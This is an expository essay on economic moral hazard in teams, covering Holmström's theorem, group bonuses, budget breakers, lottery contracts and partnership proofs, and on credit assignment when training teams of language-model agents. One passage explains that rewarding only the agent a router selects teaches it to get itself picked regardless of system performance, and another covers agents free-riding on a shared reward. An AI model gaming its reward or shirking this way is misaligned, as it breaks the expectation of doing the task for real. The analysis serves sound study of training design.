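# Moral hazard in teams and the assignment of credit among AI agents

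## What is a team, to an economist and to a designer of learning agents?

When several people produce one result together and nobody can see how much effort each puts in, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard in teams, and have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly with firms and partnerships in mind. Engineers who train several AI agents to work as a group now face a similar problem, which they call credit assignment.

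When two workers load a truck with crates too heavy for one person, neither has a pile of his own that a foreman could count. If the truck is only half full at noon, the foreman cannot tell from the truck which of them was holding back. This example comes from *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972), which builds a theory of the firm on such cases. *The Economic Analysis of Teams* (Levenson, 2011) uses it to illustrate work that only a team can do.

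In a team of language models, one model might draft a plan, another carry it out and a third check the work, after which a grader scores only the final answer. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run as leaving a long record of messages and a single outcome. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the plan was bad, the execution was careless or the checker missed an error. Both cases are team production, because several agents' inputs yield one joint output that nobody can divide into individual products.

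### The economist's terms

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, describes the standard model, which comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Each member i of the team chooses an effort, aᵢ, which is any input that is costly to the member and that the others cannot observe. The effort cost, vᵢ(aᵢ), is the smallest payment that would persuade the member to supply that effort. Together the efforts produce an output x, measured in money, which everybody can see. A member's gain is pay minus effort cost.

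Pay can depend only on the team's total output, x, because nothing else is visible. A sharing rule is a contract that sets each member's pay, sᵢ(x), for every level of output. It satisfies budget balance if the payments always add up to exactly x, with no money thrown away or added from outside. Efficient effort levels maximise the surplus, which is output minus everyone's effort costs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only their own choice.

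Suppose the two loaders split the output equally. Each can work hard or take it easy, and each finds the fatigue of hard work as bad as losing $25.

| Who works hard | Output | Total effort cost | Surplus | Each loader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $100 | $50 | $50 | $25 and $25 |
| One | $60 | $25 | $35 | $5 for the hard worker, $30 for the other |
| Neither | $30 | $0 | $30 | $15 and $15 |

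Effort is efficient when both loaders work hard. But a loader who eases off while the other keeps working hard saves $25 of fatigue and loses only $20 of pay, his half of the $40 fall in output, so he is $5 better off. If the other has already eased off, working hard would earn him $15 but cost him $25 in fatigue, so he eases off then too. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom row, where both ease off and together forgo $20 of surplus. Supplying less than the efficient effort because others share the benefit is called free-riding, or shirking. Changing the equal split does not generally solve the problem, since Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that, under quite general conditions, no sharing rule with budget balance can make efficient effort an equilibrium.

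Moral hazard is the general name for the incentive problem that arises when an agent would rather not take an action and those who benefit from it cannot see whether the agent does. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that the problem requires both preferences that do not align and an imperfect measure of performance. If either condition is missing, the loaders' problem disappears. A foreman who could see effort would pay a fixed wage on condition of hard work. If lifting took no effort, the equal split would work, because half of $100 is more than half of $60.

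### Learning from a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent isn't shown the right answer. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised it. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. In a language model, the policy is determined by the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the above-average attempts slightly more probable, and every token in the below-average ones slightly less probable.

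The simplest way for a designer to reward several learning agents is to give each one the full team score, which is called a shared reward. In the usual formulation, which *LangMARL* (2026) follows, that score depends on the situation and on all the agents' actions jointly. Shared rewards are common. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of ways to train teams of language models, describes several methods that broadcast the team's outcome to every agent, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

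*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent example, a model called Avalon-M1-Mini that was trained to work as a small company. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who coordinate through a message board and shared files. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Training adds up the reward that the whole organisation earned in a run, compares it with other runs of the same task, and applies the result to every token that any agent wrote. It does not estimate what each agent contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This shows that a model can learn from a reward shared by the whole team, but not how much teamwork added, because the average includes runs in which the model worked alone and the developers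 did not train a single agent with equal computing power for comparison.

Rewarding every agent for the team's result is a blunt way to train them. If the team succeeds in a run although one specialist spent the hour on a useless file, that specialist's tokens become more probable along with everyone else's. If the team fails despite a specialist's excellent work, training discourages that work. Credit assignment means working out how far each agent's actions caused the team's result, so that each can learn from its own contribution.

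The problem is older than teams of agents. When a chess program wins after forty moves, the result doesn't show which moves deserve credit, and some may have been blunders that the opponent missed. ElFadeel (2024) recounts that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the difficulty in 1961, observing that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each final success. In a team, credit must go to the right agent as well as the right moment. Avalon's training solves neither problem, because a run can last millions of tokens, spread over nine agents, and all of them receive the same score.

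### Two meanings of "team"

Economists use the word "team" in two different senses, and Levenson gives both definitions. For Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose *Economic Theory of Teams* appeared in 1972, a team is "an organization the members of which have only common interests". For Holmström it is "a group of individuals who are organized so that their productive inputs are related", which allows the members' interests to conflict.

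In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) began with the first kind because it is a particularly simple form of organisation. Its members agree about what they want. But they control different decisions and may base them on different information, according to Radner's (2018) summary in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. For example, two clerks in different cities who sell seats on the same flight both want a full plane and no overbooking. Neither gains by misleading the other, but each sees only the customers at his own desk. The theory concerns who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each clerk should follow.

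Agreement about the goal does not make such problems easy. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) based tests for language models on Marschak and Radner's theory. They extracted the smallest set of facts needed for a correct decision from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and either gave all the facts to one model or divided them among several that could communicate. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower on average when the facts were divided among a team, and it fell by a further 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the source documents. The tests did not reward agents for withholding facts. An observer who saw only the failures might still have attributed them to shirking, because a teammate who does not realise that a fact matters and one who cannot be bothered to report it both stay silent.

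Holmström's team members also contribute to a common result, but each bears a private cost of effort that the others do not feel. That one addition changes which contracts work, and an earlier paper shows how much hangs on it. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, pointed out that Marschak and Radner's teams have no incentive problem, since they have no conflict of interest, and asked how the head of an organisation could pay employees so that they behave as if they formed such a team. He began with two familiar schemes:

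- The head pays a wage to each employee who makes the right decision and nothing to one who does not. This works, but the head must know what everybody did and what everybody should have done.
- The head pays each employee a basic salary plus a fixed share of the organisation's payoff. This asks far less of the head, and in Groves's model it works for any share above zero, however small.

The second result holds, even though a half share was not enough for the loaders, because Groves's employees care only about their pay. A loader who felt no fatigue would work hard for one per cent of the output, because one per cent of $100 is more than one per cent of $60. Once hard work costs him $25, whether he works hard depends on the size of his share. Groves remarked in a footnote that a larger share would presumably motivate people more strongly, but he left the matter outside his analysis.

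How much of the economics of shirking applies to AI therefore depends largely on which of these two teams an AI team resembles. Zarov and colleagues place Avalon in Marschak and Radner's setting, and this appears right. Every agent trains on the same reward, with no separate deduction for its own effort. Each run also has a deadline, so an agent that dawdles lowers the reward of all nine agents. Other designs would look more like Holmström's. A designer might charge each agent for the computing it uses, or the agents might belong to different companies, each with its own bills. It is harder to say whether training can create something like a private disincentive to effort that nobody wrote into the reward.

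### Motivating an agent and informing it

Credit can motivate an agent, by giving it a reason to do what is good for the team, and it can inform an agent, by letting it find out which of its actions were good for the team. These two purposes are easy to confuse. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, observes that mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome, can often be seen as a form of credit assignment. The comparison has some merit, but the two fields usually deal with different kinds of ignorance. The foreman doesn't know how hard the loader is lifting, but the loader does, and he knows that lifting harder would fill the truck sooner. In Avalon, any agent can read a teammate's full record, and so can the developers, but nobody knows which of the thousands of recorded steps helped.

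A reward can give agents a sound motive but poor information. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied systems in which several agents each propose an answer and a router picks one to send out. They proved that a shared reward pushes every agent, on average, in the direction that improves the system's score. But the information is poor because each agent's update also depends on the luck of all the others.

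Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked distorts incentives, because an agent learns to get itself picked whether or not that improves the system's performance. In one of their examples, the router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time, and both agents are right. The first agent adds nothing, since without it the router would have sent out the second agent's equally good answer. Yet it receives 0.8 of the reward on average.

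More experience can help agents learn from poor information, but the amount they need can grow with the size of the team. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, agents that learn from a global reward alone need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. When agents can use their own reward signals, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 would multiply the examples needed by about 100 in the first case and about 3 in the second. Avalon's nine agents were few enough to learn from the global reward, but training took large batches of 200 groups of runs at the start and up to 900 later, with 16 runs in each group. Its developers say it is unclear whether the method alone would work with hundreds of agents.

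Experience doesn't help the two loaders, because after a thousand trucks each just knows more precisely that hard work costs him $25 and brings him $20.

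## Why can no way of dividing the output make every member work efficiently?

If an equal split tempts the two loaders to ease off, changing the split will not keep both of them working hard. While his partner works hard, a loader who eases off saves $25 of fatigue and lowers output by $40. He will keep working hard only if easing off would cut his pay by at least $25, or 62.5% of the fall in output. The same is true of the other loader, so a $40 fall in output would have to cut their combined pay by at least $50. But their combined pay equals the output, so it would fall by only $40.

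If hard work had cost each loader only $15, the equal split would have worked, because easing off would still have cost each of them $20. The loaders' problem therefore depends on the particular numbers, but Holmström showed that when members can vary their effort by small amounts, the problem arises whatever the numbers are.

### What Holmström proved

Holmström's 1982 theorem concerns a team of two or more members, each of whom chooses how much effort to make, from zero upwards. Their efforts alone determine the output, with no element of luck, as *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) makes explicit when restating the model. Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, and each further unit of effort adds no more than the one before. Each member's cost of effort also rises smoothly, and each further unit adds at least as much to that cost as the one before.

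The members interact only once, so nobody can punish a colleague later for slacking. They care only about their own pay and effort, and a dollar gained matters as much to them as a dollar lost. As before, pay can depend only on total output, and the budget must balance. The efficient plan requires some effort from every member and leaves a positive surplus.

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. The result covers more than percentage splits. In Border's version, a rule may give one member everything at some levels of output and nothing at others, and it may fine members any amount, provided that the fines go to their teammates.

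### A firm of six workers

In a hypothetical firm of six workers, each unit of effort adds $1.50 to revenue, no matter who supplies it. A worker who supplies e units of effort bears a cost of e²/100 dollars, so the first unit costs one cent and the 75th costs $1.49. Economists have also used these numbers in a laboratory experiment.

It is efficient for a worker to add effort as long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. At effort e, the extra cost per unit is e/50 dollars, the slope of e²/100. It reaches the extra revenue of $1.50 per unit at an effort of 75. If all six work at 75, total effort is 450 and revenue is $675. Each worker then receives $112.50 and bears an effort cost of $56.25, for a net gain of $56.25.

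Now the six share revenue equally, and each worker chooses his own effort. Another unit of effort still brings in $1.50, but the worker who supplies it receives only 25 cents. He stops at 12.5 units, where a little more effort costs him 25 cents per unit. This is his best choice whatever the other five do, because in this firm their effort doesn't change how much his adds to revenue. Revenue comes to $112.50. Each worker receives $18.75, bears a cost of $1.56 and comes out about $17.20 ahead, less than a third of what each would have gained if all six had worked efficiently.

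A mutual promise to work at 75 would not help. If the other five kept it, the sixth could drop to 12.5, losing $15.63 in pay but saving $54.69 in effort.

Unequal percentages do no better. Suppose worker i receives a fixed share sᵢ of revenue. He earns 1.5sᵢ for each unit of effort, so he stops where eᵢ/50 = 1.5sᵢ, which gives eᵢ = 75sᵢ. A worker with half the revenue supplies 37.5 units, and one with all of it supplies the efficient 75 while the other five do nothing. Because the shares add up to one, total effort is always 75, and changing the shares only moves effort from one worker to another. Equal shares are the best of the fixed percentages here because each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so six people can supply 75 units with less discomfort than one.

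Nothing in this calculation depends on there being six workers, so total effort stays at 75 however large the team.

| Workers sharing equally | Effort of each | Total effort | Revenue | Net gain of each | Revenue at efficient effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | $112.50 | $56.25 | $112.50 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 75 | $112.50 | $42.19 | $225 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 75 | $112.50 | $17.19 | $675 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 | $112.50 | $1.12 | $11,250 |

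A hundred partners together do as much work as a sole owner. This exact equality comes from the cost formula, under which halving a worker's reward per unit of effort halves his effort. If the cost rose with the cube of effort instead, total effort under equal sharing would grow with the square root of the number of workers, but it would still fall further behind the efficient total, which grows in proportion to their number.

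### The short proof

A contract can change each member's share as output rises. It could, for example, pay one worker a tenth of the first $300 of revenue and half of everything after that, or switch gradually from one division to another. A short argument shows that no contract in which pay changes smoothly with output can make every member work efficiently. For such a contract, let sᵢ′ be the slope of member i's pay, or how much it rises per extra dollar of output. Let pᵢ be the output added by a little more effort from member i, per unit of effort, and vᵢ′ the cost of that effort to the member, also per unit.

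1. At the efficient efforts, pᵢ = vᵢ′ for every member. If a little more effort produced more than it cost, the team should have more of it, and if it produced less, the team should have less.
2. In an equilibrium, sᵢ′ × pᵢ = vᵢ′ for every member, because each weighs the cost of effort against the extra pay alone.
3. Both conditions can hold only if sᵢ′ = 1 for every member. Each must receive the whole of any extra output.
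4. With a balanced budget, the payments always add up to the output, so their slopes add up to one. But n members who each need a slope of one need slopes that add up to n, which is impossible when n is more than one.

In the firm of six, a worker at 75 will supply the last bit of effort only if he receives the full $1.50 per unit it brings in. To motivate all six this way, the firm would have to pay $9 for every $1.50 it earned.

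The difficulty disappears with a single worker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) describes a "franchise contract", in which the worker pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps everything the business earns. His pay then rises by a dollar for every extra dollar the business earns, so he works efficiently if he can afford the fee and does not mind the risk. Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that selling the business to a whole team does not work, because the new owners face the same problem as the old one.

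Border calls this short argument a "fake proof" because a contract need not be smooth. For example, it can include a bonus that disappears if revenue falls one cent short of a target. Pay has no slope at such a jump, so the third and fourth steps don't apply there. Suppose a contract pays each worker $112.50 if revenue reaches $675, but gives all the revenue to the first worker if it falls short. The other five have a strong incentive to work at 75, since each would lose $112.50 by slackening and save at most $56.25. But the first worker can raise his pay from $112.50 to $673.50 by cutting his effort by a single unit.

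Under a balanced budget, money taken from some members has to go to others, and here it went to a member who could trigger the penalty himself. Another contract might avoid this flaw, so proving that no balanced-budget contract can make every member work efficiently requires an argument that doesn't depend on the slopes of members' pay.

### The general proof

Suppose someone offers the six workers a balanced contract, with any number of jumps, and promises that all six will choose 75. We can test this promise by comparing the contract's payments at revenues of $675 and $672.

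Any one of the six workers could have caused the $3 shortfall by cutting his effort from 75 to 73, which would save him $2.96 in effort costs. To deter all six, the contract must pay each of them at least $2.96 less when revenue is $672 than when it is $675. Revenue is $672 whoever slackened, so the contract cannot cut only that worker's pay. It has to cut all six workers' pay, by at least $17.76 in total. But revenue has fallen by only $3, so a balanced contract can cut total pay by only $3. At least one worker must then lose less than $2.96, and he gains by slackening.

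Border's notes fill gaps in the proof in Holmström's appendix and extend this reasoning to every team that meets the assumptions. A slightly shortened version of the argument follows.

1. Suppose that some balanced sharing rule does make the efficient efforts an equilibrium. Call the efficient output x*, and choose a small amount of output, ε.
2. Because output varies continuously with effort, each member could, acting alone, lower it to exactly x* − ε. One member might have to cut more effort than another to do so, but the resulting output is the same.
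3. Write cⱼ for the effort cost that member j would save. Since nobody gains by deviating from an equilibrium, the loss of pay must be at least as large as the saving: sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ cⱼ.
4. Add up these inequalities for all n members. The budget balances at both levels of output, so the losses of pay add up to x* − (x* − ε), which is ε. Hence ε ≥ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.
5. At the efficient efforts, a little effort costs as much as it produces. When ε is very small, each member who lowers output by ε therefore saves almost exactly ε, and the n savings add up to almost exactly nε.
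6. So ε would have to be at least as large as something very close to nε. With two or more members, that is impossible.

The fifth step works only for small reductions in effort. Suppose the firm has two workers and one of them stops work altogether. Revenue falls by $112.50, and he saves effort worth $56.25 to him. A balanced contract can deter both workers from stopping, because the drop in revenue is exactly enough to take $56.25 from each. If one of them only cuts his effort from 75 to 73, he saves $2.96. The contract would then have to take $5.92 from the two workers together, but revenue falls by only $3. Small cuts are harder to deter because the worker saves almost as much as the whole team loses. The theorem does not apply to loaders who find hard work only as bad as losing $15, because they cannot ease off slightly.

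Each step also depends on an assumption that may fail in practice. When members have only a few possible effort levels, the second step can fail, because one member's slacking may produce an output that no other member's slacking would. Legros and Matthews proved in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships* (1993) that such partnerships can usually sustain full efficiency. They found the same for some partnerships whose output depends on the scarcest input and so does not vary smoothly with effort.

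The third step depends on output being a single observable number. *Joint Production in Teams* extends the model to output with several dimensions. It shows that a balanced and efficient contract generally exists if and only if the number of separate efforts the members choose, divided by n − 1, is less than the number of dimensions of output. For six workers with one effort each, that ratio is 6/5, so one dimension is too few and two are enough.

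Adding up the members' losses in dollars, as the fourth step does, makes sense only if a dollar always matters equally. Rasmusen showed that balanced contracts can be efficient when members dislike risk strongly enough. The argument also assumes that members work together only once. A member who expects to work with the same people again has more to lose than today's pay, and *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) cites repeated play as one of two simple solutions. The other is to let total pay fall by more than output does, for instance by penalizing the whole group.

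### What the theorem does not prove

Writers in other fields often state Holmström's result more strongly than he did. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, a technical report on software teams and groups of AI agents, credit him with establishing that "the Nash equilibrium is universal shirking". If shirking means working less than the efficient amount, this fairly describes six workers who share equally. But Yu and Pant go further and say that each member reasons he should minimise effort, because he bears its full cost and receives only a fraction of its benefit.

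A worker in the firm of six would still do some work, because his first unit of effort earns him 25 cents and costs him one cent. He keeps adding effort until he reaches 12.5 units, a sixth of the efficient level.

Effort does fall to the minimum in some models. The two loaders made the minimum effort because easing off was their only alternative to hard work. The six workers would do the same if every unit of effort cost 50 cents, however much they had already done, since nobody would spend 50 cents to earn 25. The stronger claim may have spread because simple examples like these are convenient for teaching. In each example, effort falls to the minimum because of an extra assumption about what members can choose or what effort costs.

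The distinction matters when comparing the theory with behaviour. Yu and Pant propose that loyalty makes real teams do better than selfish workers would. If selfish workers did nothing, any work would look like evidence of loyalty. But in the firm of six, selfish workers would still put in an effort of 12.5, so only effort above that would count.

Another version of the theorem presents it as a choice of two out of three: a balanced budget, a Nash equilibrium and efficiency. This is correct if read carefully, but it can suggest that a partnership with a balanced budget has no equilibrium. Equal sharing has a stable one, in which everybody supplies 12.5. With a balanced budget, the equilibrium efforts cannot all be efficient, but an individual member's can be, since a worker who receives all the revenue supplies the efficient 75.

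The theorem also doesn't show how much a team loses. With equal sharing, the firm of six loses about 69% of the surplus it could have had, but that figure comes from the percentage contract and the cost formula, and other balanced contracts may do much better. Even under Holmström's assumptions, an inefficient outcome can be very close to an efficient one. Legros and Matthews found balanced contracts that come close to full efficiency in a large class of partnerships, including ones with smooth output and costs. How close they come depends on how large a loss the partners can bear. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges this possibility and cites their work in a footnote, though the same document says that pay that involves sharing a joint output always leads to an inefficient outcome. That claim is too strong for teams outside Holmström's assumptions.

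Holmström argued that partnerships that divide all their output among the people who produce it are at a disadvantage to firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate, because someone in such a firm can administer a contract under which payments to the workers do not add up to the total output.

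## Which contracts escape Holmström's result, and what does each cost?

Holmström's remedy was to give up the balanced budget. A contract can deter all six workers from shirking if it can cut their combined pay by more than revenue falls and send the difference to an outsider. Later economists found ways to keep the money inside the team by relaxing other assumptions, such as that members don't mind risk or that they all work at the same time.

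### A bonus for the whole group

Suppose the firm of six pays each worker $80 if revenue reaches $675, the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. If the other five each supply 75 units of effort, the sixth can secure the bonus by doing the same. His effort costs him $56.25, so he gains $23.75. If he supplies any less, he loses the bonus, so his best alternative is to supply no effort and break even. Supplying more than 75 units would raise his effort cost but not his pay. Efficient effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

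Border's general rule is that each member's bonus must exceed that member's effort cost, and the bonuses must total less than the efficient output. Here any bonus between $56.25 and $112.50 works. The incentive doesn't weaken as the team grows, because a worker who shirks still loses his whole bonus.

But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to stay idle. If five workers do nothing, the sixth would have to supply all 450 units himself, at a cost of $2,025, to get $80, so he does best to stay idle too.

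The bonus also doesn't determine how the work is divided. A worker would supply up to 89 units to keep his $80, so five workers might supply 80 units each while the sixth supplies only 50. Each of the five still comes out $16 ahead and can't gain by doing less. The sixth comes out $55 ahead. Revenue reaches its target, but the effort costs the team $7.50 more than if they shared the work evenly.

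A group penalty can also punish people for bad luck. If a broken machine costs the firm $3 of revenue, six people who all worked at 75 lose their pay. Some organizations have used group penalties anyway. The political scientist Thomas Hammond recalled that the air force used one during his basic training to make whoever had damaged the barracks own up.

The penalty must also be credible. If revenue comes in at $672 and the contract requires the firm to destroy it, every worker would rather tear up the contract and share the money. Foreseeing this, workers will expect a $3 shortfall to cost each of them only a share of the $3, and they will slacken as they did under equal sharing. As Rasmusen explains, the team therefore needs to promise the money to an outsider, who will not agree to tear up the contract when he is owed $672. Economists call this person a budget breaker, and Holmström thought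 that breaking the budget, more than watching the workers, was the main job of a firm's principal.

### The outsider who profits from failure

With bonuses of $80, the budget breaker keeps $195 when the team meets its target. If one worker supplies one unit too little effort, the budget breaker keeps $673.50. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that such an arrangement creates its own moral hazard. The budget breaker could secretly offer one worker $81 to leave out one unit of effort. The worker would receive $1 more than his bonus and save $1.49 of effort, and the budget breaker would keep $592.50 after paying him. The other five workers would each receive no bonus for $56.25 of effort.

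A different contract removes the idle equilibrium but not the temptation. Each worker receives the firm's entire revenue and pays the budget breaker a fixed fee of $562.50. Each unit of effort earns the worker who supplies it $1.50, so he chooses 75 units whatever he expects the others to do. When all six do so, each receives $675 and keeps $112.50 after the fee. The budget breaker collects $675 in revenue and $3,375 in fees and pays out $4,050, so it breaks even.

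When a worker withholds one unit of effort, revenue falls by $1.50, but the budget breaker pays the six workers $9 less, so he gains $7.50. A worker who withholds his 75th unit gives up $1.50 of pay and saves $1.49 of effort, so a two-cent bribe would persuade him. A bribe of a little over $56.25 would persuade him to stay idle altogether, and the budget breaker would gain $562.50 before paying the bribe. Each of the five honest colleagues would lose $112.50, their entire expected pay.

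Workers also need savings to sign such a contract. A worker who worked at 75 while the other five stayed idle would owe the budget breaker $450.

Eswaran and Kotwal offered their objection to explain why firms rely far more on supervisors than on group penalties, even though supervisors cost money and a group penalty costs almost nothing to run. Hiring a second outsider to keep the first one honest would not help much, because the second would also have to profit from something.

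The health economist Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that workers can keep a budget breaker honest, and Hammond and Gary Miller disputed this in 1992. The Japanese review *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisation"; 鵜野, 2024) traces the exchange.

Gaynor first replied that workers can usually see what their team produced. In a model without luck, a shortfall proves that somebody shirked, and if the contract gives nobody a reason to shirk on their own, it suggests a bribe. The workers can then dismiss the budget breaker and give the forfeited money to charity. Hammond and Miller answered that workers with enough power to dismiss him could also use it to get their money back, so the group penalty would deter nobody. If output also depends on luck, a shortfall doesn't prove that anyone shirked. Hammond and Miller also doubted that workers in a large firm can check the figures. When the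 chemical company DuPont introduced a bonus tied to profits in its fibres division in 1988, a union representative asked how employees were supposed to know whether they had reached the target.

Gaynor also argued that competition would discipline budget breakers, because others would offer to do the job without the illicit profit. Hammond and Miller replied that a budget breaker about to retire has no future job to protect. If workers expect him to cheat in his last year, they will dismiss him a year early. The year before then becomes his last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This standard argument about games with a known end demands more foresight than most people have, so reputation may restrain real budget breakers more than it does in the model.

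Gaynor's simplest proposal was to pay the budget breaker a fixed fee. With bonuses of $80, the $195 left over could cover the fee. The budget breaker would then gain nothing from a shortfall, but Hammond and Miller asked who would receive the forfeited revenue instead. Any recipient, even a charity, would gain from a shortfall and so have a reason to bribe a worker, as the budget breaker did before.

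Making a team forfeit money when it falls short replaces one incentive problem with another. If nobody receives the money, everybody wants to renegotiate, and if somebody does, that person wants the team to fail. How much the recipient's incentive matters depends on whether they can make side deals with the workers. A tax office would gain as much from a shortfall as a director would, but it is much less likely to bribe a worker to cause one.

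### Punishing members at random

Rasmusen's contracts for members who dislike risk need no outsider. When revenue falls short, the members enter a lottery, and the losers' money goes to the winners. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one member chosen at random loses everything, and the rest share the proceeds. Under a "massacre" contract, one member chosen at random receives everything, and all the rest lose.

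Suppose one of the six workers cuts his effort from 75 to 12.5, which lowers revenue to $581.25. He then faces one of these lotteries:

| Contract | If he is lucky | If he is unlucky |
|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat, no fine | $116.25 (chance 5/6) | $0 (chance 1/6) |
| Scapegoat, $1,000 fine | $316.25 (chance 5/6) | −$1,000 (chance 1/6) |
| Massacre, no fine | $581.25 (chance 1/6) | $0 (chance 5/6) |
| Massacre, $1,000 fine | $5,581.25 (chance 1/6) | −$1,000 (chance 5/6) |

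All four lotteries pay $96.88 on average, a sixth of the revenue. If the worker had kept his effort at 75, he would have come out $56.25 ahead for certain. His effort now costs him only $1.56, so he gains by slackening if the lottery is worth more than $57.81 to him. A worker who doesn't mind risk values it at $96.88 and slackens, as Holmström's theorem predicts. A cautious worker would still slacken under the scapegoat contract without a fine, since he is very likely to get $116.25. But he may well prefer a certain $57.81 to one chance in six of $581.25, and few people would accept five chances in six of losing $1,000.

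Rasmusen proved that a contract of this kind makes efficient effort an equilibrium if the members can bear large enough losses or dislike risk strongly enough. He also proved that, for identical members, a massacre works whenever any balanced contract does, because it is the riskiest lottery with a given average and limit on losses. In equilibrium everybody works, so nobody faces the lottery.

That last point assumes that luck plays no part in production, which Rasmusen called a major weakness of the model. If revenue sometimes fell short by accident, the massacre contract would ruin five innocent people, and the milder scapegoat contract might be better. The efficient outcome also may not be the only equilibrium.

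Random punishment also needs commitment, but for a shorter time than destroying output does. If revenue is low, all six workers would rather cancel the lottery and share the money until the draw is held. After the draw, the winner will refuse to cancel. Rasmusen suggested making the draw automatic and immediate, or holding it before anyone knows the revenue. In that case only a worker who had shirked would have a reason to object, since the lottery cannot hurt a team that has met its target. Before the draw, no member stands to gain from the team's failure, whereas a budget breaker does.

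### A partner who is occasionally idle

The nearly efficient contracts of Legros and Matthews work by having one partner take an inefficient action with a small probability. They need neither an outsider nor risk-averse partners. Legros (1989) had already argued in his doctoral thesis that partners could almost eliminate moral hazard by dividing the output suitably, contrary to what he called a well-established belief.

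In the firm of six, this partner is Ada. The other five supply 75 units each. Ada usually does too, but with a probability of one in a hundred she does nothing, and nobody else knows when. Revenue is $675 if she works and $562.50 if she is idle. If it falls below $562.50, at least one of the other five must have slackened, because Ada's idleness alone could not reduce it that far. The contract can therefore fine the other five and pay the money to her.

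The following terms would work:

- If revenue is $562.50 or more, Ada receives $56.25 plus the cost of the effort she must have supplied if the others worked at 75. The other five share the rest equally, which gives them $112.50 each when she works and $101.25 each when she is idle.
- If revenue is below $562.50, each of the other five pays Ada $4,600, and she keeps the revenue as well.

Ada comes out $56.25 ahead however much she works, so she is willing to be idle now and then. If a colleague slacks off, Ada is probably working, and his pay hardly falls. Before counting the fine, he can gain about $46.95 on average. But Ada has a one in a hundred chance of being idle, and then he pays $4,600 instead of receiving $101.25. That risk costs him $47.01 on average, which is just enough to deter him.

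Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium. When Ada is idle, the team loses $56.25 of a possible $337.50 in surplus, which comes to 56 cents on average. The team could cut the average loss to about 6 cents by having her idle only once in a thousand times, but the fine would then have to be about $46,800. Legros and Matthews found this trade-off between efficiency and possible losses.

The arrangement is fragile because Ada does equally well whether she works or not, so she has no reason to be idle exactly once in a hundred times. If her colleagues came to believe that she always works, they would slacken. She would also collect $23,000 in fines if a colleague slackened while she was idle. She could therefore afford to bribe a colleague to slacken, which is the same temptation that a budget breaker outside the team faces.

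### Outcomes that point to different people

When luck affects output, a contract can sometimes do better, because slacking by different people may cause different problems. Suppose an assembler and an inspector produce a machine together. If both work hard, the machine has an 80% chance of being good, a 10% chance of being late and a 10% chance of being faulty. The chance that it is late rises to 40% if the assembler slacks, and the chance that it is faulty rises to 40% if the inspector slacks. Slacking saves either of them $25 of effort.

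The two can agree that the assembler pays the inspector $100 if the machine is late, and that the inspector pays the assembler $100 if it is faulty. Slacking then costs either of them an extra $30 on average, which is more than it saves. The budget always balances, and when both work hard the fines cancel out on average. A fine doesn't prove that the person paying it slacked, since a machine can be late by bad luck. The fine for lateness only requires that lateness be more likely when the assembler slacks and no more likely when the inspector does.

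d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, state the general requirement, which they call compatibility. Choose a way of slacking for each member, and compare how each would shift the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The efficient actions are compatible if there is no shift that every member could have caused, apart from no shift at all. When this condition holds, there is a balanced contract that makes efficient effort an equilibrium and leaves everyone willing to take part. The contract may need large payments. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, found that when partners can lose only so much, their average limit decides whether efficiency is possible, so a rich partner can make up for a poor one.

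Compatibility holds for almost all ways effort might affect outcomes, provided there are enough different outcomes. But it fails in some ordinary cases, such as a collection for a public good, where only the total matters. In many of these cases, including the collection, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet get close to efficiency by letting members vary their actions at random, as Ada does.

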